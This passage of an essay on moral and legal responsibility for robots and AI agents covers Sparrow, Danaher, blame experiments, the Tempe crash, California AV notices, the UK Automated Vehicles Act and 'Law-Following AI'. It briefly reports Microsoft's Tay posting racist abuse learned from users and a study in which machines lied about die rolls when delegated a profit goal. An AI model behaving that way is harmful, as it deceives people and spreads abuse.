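The claim about understanding is open to doubt. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can still learn that inflicting it is wrong. Véliz can answer that they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief or fear, and can reason from those. This reply raises the question of how much experience is enough. Semler, who thinks that a being without feelings could be morally responsible, would say that no such experience is needed.

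Véliz's point about valuing is stronger. Bankruptcy is bad for a shopkeeper, but if someone scraps the delivery robot, the company loses something and it is hard to see how this is bad *for the robot*. Frankfurt's account of caring requires a carer who can be worse off. A functionalist could reply that being worse off is one more role that a machine might fill, for instance by having needs that its other goals depend on. The argument may go no further, because it has become the general dispute about whether function is enough for feeling, and robots provide no new evidence about that.

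Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, avoids the dispute by treating commitment as a standing that people have in a practice of assessing one another, not as an inner capacity. When a man says that he will feed his neighbour's cat, she may rely on him, complain if the cat goes hungry, and trust him less afterwards, and he may do the same to her. Fenoglio argues that language models contribute sentences to this practice but have no standing in it, and that making them more capable can't change that. Evidence that a model can report on its own internal states is also irrelevant on this view, because a report counts as a commitment only if somebody can hold the speaker to it.

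If commitment is a standing that people confer, a delivery robot's persistent goal isn't a promise to the customer, because the customer can complain only to the company. But it's not obvious why people couldn't confer that standing on robots, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might. If a legislature declared that robots owe apologies, most people would think it had made a mistake, and they would probably explain the mistake by mentioning something the robots lacked, such as any interest in being trusted. It is therefore hard to leave inner capacities out of the account entirely.

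Burgess is more willing to extend responsibility to AI agents. He uses Promise Theory, which he first introduced to model software agents. In this theory, no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. He holds that an agent that makes its own decisions is responsible for what it accepts and does, since it could have refused. He imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, later as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. However, the theory also counts a door handle as "promising" to open the door, through its shape and position. Such a broad notion of promising may help trace how a failure spread through a network, but it is much too weak to show that the thing making the promise was committed to anything. Burgess himself says that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it.

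### A guard and a patrol robot

Suppose a woman is slumped over the wheel of a parked car at two in the morning, with the engine running. If a K5 comes past and its software recognises her as a person in the car park after hours, it sends an alert with pictures to the control room, as the client has asked. The man in the control room has gone home ill and nobody has replaced him, so the alert goes unread. The robot continues its patrol.

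Many security firms also tell human guards to observe and report rather than step in. A guard on the same round might therefore begin as the robot does, by radioing the control room. When nobody answers, she has followed the procedure as well as the robot has. But she radioed to get help for the woman, and no help is coming. So she tries the radio again, bangs on the window, phones for an ambulance and, if she smells exhaust fumes, looks for something to break the glass with. The next day she may ask her manager why the control room was empty.

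Engineers can close this particular gap by programming the robot to phone the emergency services if no one acknowledges an alert within a minute, which would make it a better robot. If the phone network were down, it would need a further instruction, perhaps to sound its siren. Each added instruction moves the point at which the robot runs out of instructions. With enough of them, it might save more people than human guards do, since guards fall asleep and miss rounds. The power cut in San Francisco is a reason for some caution, because the requests that held up Waymo's cars were themselves a safeguard for unusual situations.

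Suppose instead that the guard radios, hears nothing, shrugs and walks on. Her behaviour is the same as the robot's, and the woman in the car may die either way. People will ask the guard how she could have left the woman there, and "I followed the procedure" will sound like an admission of fault. Cogo Guebara might have asked the K5 in Huntington Park the same question when it rolled away from her, but she would not have meant it literally. The people who could answer would be those working for Knightscope or its client.

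The shrugging guard wasn't committed to the woman's safety but could have been, and had taken a job in which other people counted on that commitment. The K5 patrols the same route and has the same radio link, but it had no concern for the woman that it could set aside.

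## Who is blamed, punished or fined when a robot does harm

In 1979 a robot that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker, Robert Williams. Four years later a jury awarded his family $10 million against the robot's manufacturer. Nobody considered punishing the robot, which had operated as usual. The jury only had to decide whether the manufacturer should have made it safer.

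Philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps think responsibility for harm will get harder to assign as machines become more autonomous, because their makers may be unable to foresee or prevent the harm. This raises the question of whether a machine could be blamed when no person can fairly be.

### Punishing a machine

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the aircraft does it.

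If the programmers warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, the buyers accepted the risk. If the aircraft also learns from experience, it may do things that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks it is also less fair to hold the commanding officer responsible the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose their targets.

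That leaves the machine, and for Sparrow, holding it morally responsible means treating it as fit for blame or praise, and so for punishment or reward. We must therefore be able to imagine punishing it. We could dock its wages, lock it up or send a current through its damage sensors, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. Hearing that the robot's gears need oil or that it has missed its evening chess won't satisfy a grieving relative. As a test, he suggests imagining that we have punished the wrong machine. If we wouldn't feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it something, then we weren't punishing it.

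A machine that passed this test would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow likens the robots we can foresee to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but can't fully understand the moral weight of their actions. He thinks justice in war requires that someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

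The argument assumes that a machine's autonomy reduces everyone else's responsibility. Sparrow concedes in a note that this is an oversimplification, because other people may share responsibility for the circumstances in which an agent acts. This matters a good deal for commercial robots, because the company that runs a fleet of taxis chooses their streets, hours and software, and keeps choosing them after every accident. It has far more control over its cars than parents have over a grown-up son. After the school bus violations, Waymo rewrote its cars' software in under a fortnight.

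He also moves too quickly from responsibility to punishment. A woman who forgets her best friend's birthday is responsible for forgetting it, and her friend may be hurt, but she owes an apology and nobody thinks of punishing her. So a machine that could not be punished might still be responsible, if it could owe someone an apology and give a meaningful one.

Some harms will still have no culprit, and the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think this can be acceptable. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient about future military robots, explains their view with the example of a bridge. If engineers rightly build a bridge to withstand the worst storm in 500 years, and a once-in-1,000-years storm brings it down, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would allow an autonomous weapon if it put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and the risk was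 as low as the technology permitted.

The essay's objection is that we don't treat soldiers this way. Even if a well-trained battalion committed fewer war crimes than any other, we would still want to try a soldier who committed one. That is true, but the objection works only if the robot is more like the soldier than like the bridge. A robot taxi seems to be somewhere in between. Unlike a bridge, it makes choices, but we have seen little reason to think it can choose to do wrong.

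### Anger without a target

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher separates two problems that Sparrow's question combines. The first is compensation. To win damages for negligence, an injured person normally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to meet a reasonable standard of care. If a robot learned to do something that no reasonable manufacturer could have foreseen, she may lose. Legislators can solve this fairly easily by making manufacturers pay whether or not they were at fault (strict liability) or by setting up an insurance fund.

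The other problem is retribution, the punishment that wrongdoers deserve. A fund can pay an injured cyclist's hospital bills, but that doesn't settle who, if anyone, deserves to be punished for running her over. Danaher argues that people look for a culprit when someone is harmed, that robots will cause more harm as they take on more jobs, and that often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve the punishment people want. He calls the result a retribution gap.

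Danaher draws his evidence about people from psychology. People readily see agency in things that move by themselves, and they will pay to punish strangers who break a group's norms. When experimenters ask them to set punishments, they respond more to how blameworthy the offender was than to what would deter others, even if they have said they care about deterrence. Danaher thinks a robot's makers will usually have been neither malicious nor reckless, and that a large team will share any remaining fault, so no member's share will come close to the seriousness of the harm.

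Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution has no grounds for complaint if nobody deserves punishment for the harm, because then nobody is escaping it. But he worries that people will punish someone anyway. After Uber's car killed the woman in Tempe, people in the nearby city of Chandler threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, though Waymo had nothing to do with her death.

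Perhaps people could take their anger out on the robots, as some in Chandler did. Danaher's example is Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the British comedy *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. The scene is funny because viewers can see that the car doesn't deserve it, even if beating it satisfies Basil and so seems to close the gap. Danaher also sees a danger to the public in blaming robots. In studies he cites, people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing, and they held robots more responsible the more human they looked. A company could therefore protect itself by selling robots that look human and don't explain what they are doing.

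Legislators could instead make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Managers who knew the rule in advance could decide whether to take the risk, and would have a strong reason to fit an off switch. Danaher warns that such a rule can clash with people's sense of who deserves what. A manager imprisoned despite taking every sensible precaution has some reason to feel like a scapegoat.

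Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and people suffer for having made them. An ambulance dispatcher with one vehicle and two dying patients might be glad to let a machine decide. The argument has some appeal in the dispatcher's case but little to do with the robots in this report. Waymo's cars faced no tragic choice at a school bus, since they only had to stop.

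### Robots that take criticism

The Gradient's essay rejects Sparrow's condition that a responsible machine must be able to suffer. It describes a robot that feels no pain but has "machine guilt". When people criticise the robot, this state represents that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and changes how it rates similar actions later. Human guilt has much the same function, but it also hurts. The essay argues that any robot will need something like this to be useful among people, because people are too unpredictable for fixed rules and criticism is one of the main ways anyone learns to get on with them.

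On this account, to blame someone is to mark their action as wrong and invite them to admit it. A robot with machine guilt could act wrongly, and it could tell its critics that they were right and that it was changing, so it would deserve blame, though only within its own line of work. For example, a robot trained to distinguish soldiers from civilians would be responsible for shooting a civilian, but for very little else.

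People might then disable the robot to express their condemnation. The essay calls this "punishment*", with an asterisk to concede that real punishment has to harm someone. We hurt human offenders partly because the pain of guilt helps them change. The essay says it is better if a robot can change without pain, and that we should be suspicious of our motives if we still want it to hurt.

A spam filter already fits part of the description. When its user marks a message as junk, the filter registers an error and treats similar messages differently, but nobody thinks it has anything to feel guilty about. The essay can fairly reply that a spam filter isn't sensitive to moral considerations, whereas the essay's robot would be. But then that sensitivity would make the robot responsible, and changing under criticism would be at most a sign that the robot had it.

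Being responsive to other people might even be a bad sign in a robot. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day it was posting racist abuse. Tay was very responsive to other people, but a responsible person also knows when to ignore them. If a passenger shouts at a taxi driver for stopping behind a school bus, we hope the driver will stay where she is and tell him why. A robot that could do this would have a much better claim to be responsible than one that gave way to whoever complained.

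A Waymo car has no machine guilt of its own, because complaints go to the company, but one could say that the company has it. After the first school bus violations, Waymo recognized a fault, treated it as serious enough for a recall and changed how its cars behaved. If responding to criticism in this way is enough for responsibility, the most obvious responsible agent in the case is Waymo, and the cars are part of that agent.

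Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, also thinks that people could hold machines responsible, and bases this on how people hold one another responsible. We fine companies, for instance, although a company is unlikely to respond with the remorse we want from a person. So some ways of holding others responsible don't depend on their feelings, and sanctions might improve a machine that learned from them. Tigard admits that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to people. He also expects sanctions to work less well on a machine that is smarter than us.

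The proposal is sensible but limited, since it achieves only about as much as training a puppy. An owner who says "no" to a puppy chewing a slipper may get a better-behaved dog, but she doesn't expect it to understand her point of view.

### Whom people blame

People sometimes blame robots. In an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), which The Gradient describes, 40 students each played a game in which they had to find seven objects to win $20. They all found at least seven, but Robovie, the humanoid robot judging the game, insisted that they had found only five. Many students argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie at least partly accountable. None held a vending machine accountable, and most held a person fully accountable.

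An experimenter was secretly controlling Robovie, though 71 per cent of the students thought it was acting on its own. The students who blamed the robot were therefore blaming the wrong party. We can learn from the experiment when people will treat a machine as accountable, which depends on how it seems to them, but not whether they are right to do so.

With cars, there is often a person to blame as well. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second one who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver was driving safely until the second took over and steered into the pedestrian. People mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver made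 a mistake and the second failed to correct it. When one of these drivers was a person and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less.

In the Tempe crash, the software failed to brake and the operator failed to watch the road. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too mildly to faults in automated cars, so leaving safety standards to juries could be a mistake. They prefer national rules.

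People are less lenient towards machines that drive alone. Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers at every level of difficulty, though they blamed both less for mistakes in difficult situations. The two results fit together if people prefer to blame a human when one is available. People may also expect more of a machine that has no one to help it.

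In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) ran two studies with 3,559 participants in all. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that had done harm, even though they didn't think the agents had mental states and doubted that punishment would deter anything or give anyone what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine.

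In another paper from 2021, Lima and colleagues reported two experiments, each with 200 people, about AI systems and humans that decide or advise on bail. Participants blamed the two about equally for the same decision and expected both to justify it. But they gave the humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as a duty to see that things go well. It is more surprising that they expected AI systems to justify their decisions, because this comes close to treating the systems as answerable. However, it may show only that people want an explanation for any decision that keeps someone in jail, and don't much mind who or what provides it.

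In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to people and machines across dozens of scenarios. They found that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by their results. This makes blame ratings harder to interpret. A survey participant who gives both a careless driver and a faulty car 70 out of 100 for blame may mean something different by each score.

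Philosophers disagree about how far such experiments could settle the question. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that people on different sides of the debate about responsibility gaps often talk past one another because they disagree about whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. Some think that facts about a person make her responsible, and that blame gets those facts right or wrong. Others think that being responsible depends on our practice of holding one another responsible. Tigard raises the same issue in a sequel to his article, asking whether responsibility is something we discover or partly a way of reacting.

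If responsibility depends on facts about the agent, the surveys are evidence about people, not robots. They matter more if it depends on our practice of blame, as Gogoshin holds, but even then they are weak evidence that robots can be responsible. That practice includes arguing, apologising, forgiving and sometimes admitting that the blame was a mistake, and a survey participant who moves a slider does almost none of this.

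People's behaviour towards machines can reveal more than their ratings. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could hand the reporting to a machine and tell it only how much to favour profit over accuracy, 12 to 16 per cent were honest.

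These people had asked the machine for profit and let it choose the method, rather than telling it to lie, which apparently made the lying easier for them to accept. This is a practical reason to be suspicious of responsibility gaps. Someone who gives a machine a vague and tempting goal has not lost control of it by bad luck, and should get little sympathy for saying afterwards that the machine made the decision.

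### After Tempe

Uber settled with the dead woman's family within weeks of the crash in March 2018. A year later, the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020, prosecutors charged the safety operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

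This looks like a moral crumple zone, a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined. She explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers.

Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but relying on the autopilot had left them little practice at this kind of flying.

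The operator in Tempe was partly at fault, and the complaint in calling her a crumple zone is that she took more than her share of the blame. The accident investigators had also faulted Uber, yet the criminal case ended with the operator on probation and no charges against the managers who had made her the last safeguard.

There were legal reasons for this outcome. A prosecutor has to prove a particular defendant's guilt, and it is much easier to prove that one woman looked down than to establish which of many people in a company acted criminally. The outcome is therefore poor evidence that the operator was most to blame, and no evidence that the car was blameless because it lacked a mind, since nobody had to decide that question.

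### A driver without a foot

A car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to take the blame. In the United States, the question of who legally counts as the driver first came up over equipment. Federal safety standards require various controls and displays to be placed where the driver can use them. Google wanted to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration who the driver would be.

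In February 2016 the agency replied that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. The agency said that if no occupant could drive, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". If a standard required the car to show its driver information, the car could therefore send that information to the software.

This didn't help Google much with the brakes. One standard required the driver to operate them with a foot control, which the software couldn't do. The agency said that it couldn't solve this by interpreting the standard and that Google would need a rule change or an exemption.

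The letter settled only how to read one set of technical standards. It did not make the software liable for anything or say that it could be at fault, though news reports at the time made it sound as if the software had gained a higher status. Similarly, a company can count as a "resident" of Delaware under a law without living there as a person would.

### Tickets for manufacturers

Police in San Bruno, California, had a different problem because the state recorded moving violations on the driver's licence, and the Waymo car had neither a driver nor a licence.

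Police can now send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance" instead. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't correct the fault, or the violations continue, the department may restrict or suspend its permit. It can also limit how many cars the company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive.

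A notice is thus more like a complaint to a licensing board than a speeding ticket. Officers can mark it for priority review if they think the car put people in danger. According to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), the company must report priority notices to the department within 24 hours and other notices within 72.

Suspending a permit is a sensible way to get a fault fixed, and probably better than fining a human driver, since a fine improves only that person's driving. The department doesn't have to find that anyone at Waymo was careless or deserves punishment, and the suspension may be justified even if everyone there did their best. For a similar reason, we take away the driving licence of someone who develops epilepsy, without blaming him for his seizures.

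Other rules deal with emergencies. Companies must run a telephone line on which fire crews and police can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. Local officials can order a company to direct its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to do so. Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, reported in October that the state would also penalise companies whose vehicles blocked emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, which is a generous limit.

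It is too early to say whether the notices work. In November 2026, Maxwell described officers' new power to issue them but reported no case in which they had used it. At least one incident that week might have warranted a notice. A video appeared to show a Waymo car speeding past traffic on a San Francisco freeway, coming close to a highway patrol car and then signaling to overtake it. The highway patrol had not commented.

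Parking is a better test, because cities have always been able to ticket a parked car without its driver. Maxwell cites figures showing that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. The 2025 and 2026 fines came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Waymo pays them through a city scheme for fleets and says it is working to park better.

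The fleet has grown, so the totals don't show that each car parks worse than before. But 577 of the tickets came from a single stretch of road near Pier 39. A person who got a second ticket in the same place would probably find somewhere else to stop. The tickets hadn't yet changed the cars' behaviour in this way, perhaps because Waymo's engineers had more urgent problems or because the company found it cheaper to pay the fines. In the same week as the freeway video, someone filmed a Waymo car driving around the city with a parking ticket still on its windscreen.

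### Dividing up the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California by dividing the driver's legal duties among several parties. Before a car may drive itself, the government has to authorise it, and a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. The Act aims for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car has a driver's seat, the person sitting there is a "user-in-charge", who has to be able to take over when the car signals them to. A taxi that carries only passengers needs a licensed operator instead.

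| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| The company behind the self-driving system | How the car drives itself |
| The user-in-charge | Insurance, the car's condition, children's seat belts, and driving after taking over |
| The licensed operator | Running a vehicle that has no user-in-charge |

If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge has not committed an offence. This protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone. The protection ends once the car has asked her to take over and given her time to do so. The length of that time matters because a person who has been reading for an hour needs longer to take over than one who has been watching the road, as the operator in Tempe was supposed to be doing.

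The Act reserves its criminal penalties for human conduct. A company that withholds safety information about its system, or gives false or misleading information, commits an offence, which is more serious if somebody dies as a result. The Act treats bad driving by the car itself as a defect, for which regulators can order changes, impose fines or withdraw the authorisation. Most people would assign blame in roughly the same way if they knew the company had lied.

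In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Victims don't have to wait for anyone to establish fault, because a 2018 Act already requires the insurer to pay them when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### Duties without rights

None of these laws places duties on the machine itself. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents would have to refuse illegal instructions, even from their owners.

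O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a criminal who wants help has to find a willing person, and people often refuse or go to the police. An AI agent that did whatever its owner asked would help with the crime. Older schemes for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each law into code, but current systems can read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think an agent could follow the law much as an employee does.

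O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a legislature could give an AI agent legal duties without any rights. They reject the common assumption that anything with legal duties must be a legal person, able to own property and sue, as companies are. Legislators can combine duties and rights as they like. A baby, for example, has many legal rights and no duties.

The proposal belongs to a literature that has mostly developed separately from the literature on robots. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, include the article among 21 peer-reviewed works on governing AI agents. They excluded 552 papers on physical machines such as self-driving cars, which they think need different governance. Inspections and permits may need to differ, but a legal duty could apply to either kind of machine.

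It is less clear what a legal duty on the agent itself would add. A machine with no money can't pay damages, and if it can't suffer, prison wouldn't punish it. The duty would have to be enforced through people, for example by a rule that no government office may use an agent until its makers have shown that it obeys the law. Lawmakers could write the same rule as a duty on the makers, but putting the duty on the agent would let a court rule the agent's act illegal without first identifying a person who intended it. That could save a lot of work when a machine takes instructions from the thousands of people it works for.

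Suppose California had given security robots a legal duty to summon help when someone pressed their emergency button. Cogo Guebara could then have complained that the K5 in Huntington Park had broken the law, and a court could have agreed without deciding whether the robot understood her or cared. The court would still have had to send its order to Knightscope or the police department, because the robot could not connect the button itself or feel ashamed that nobody had connected it.
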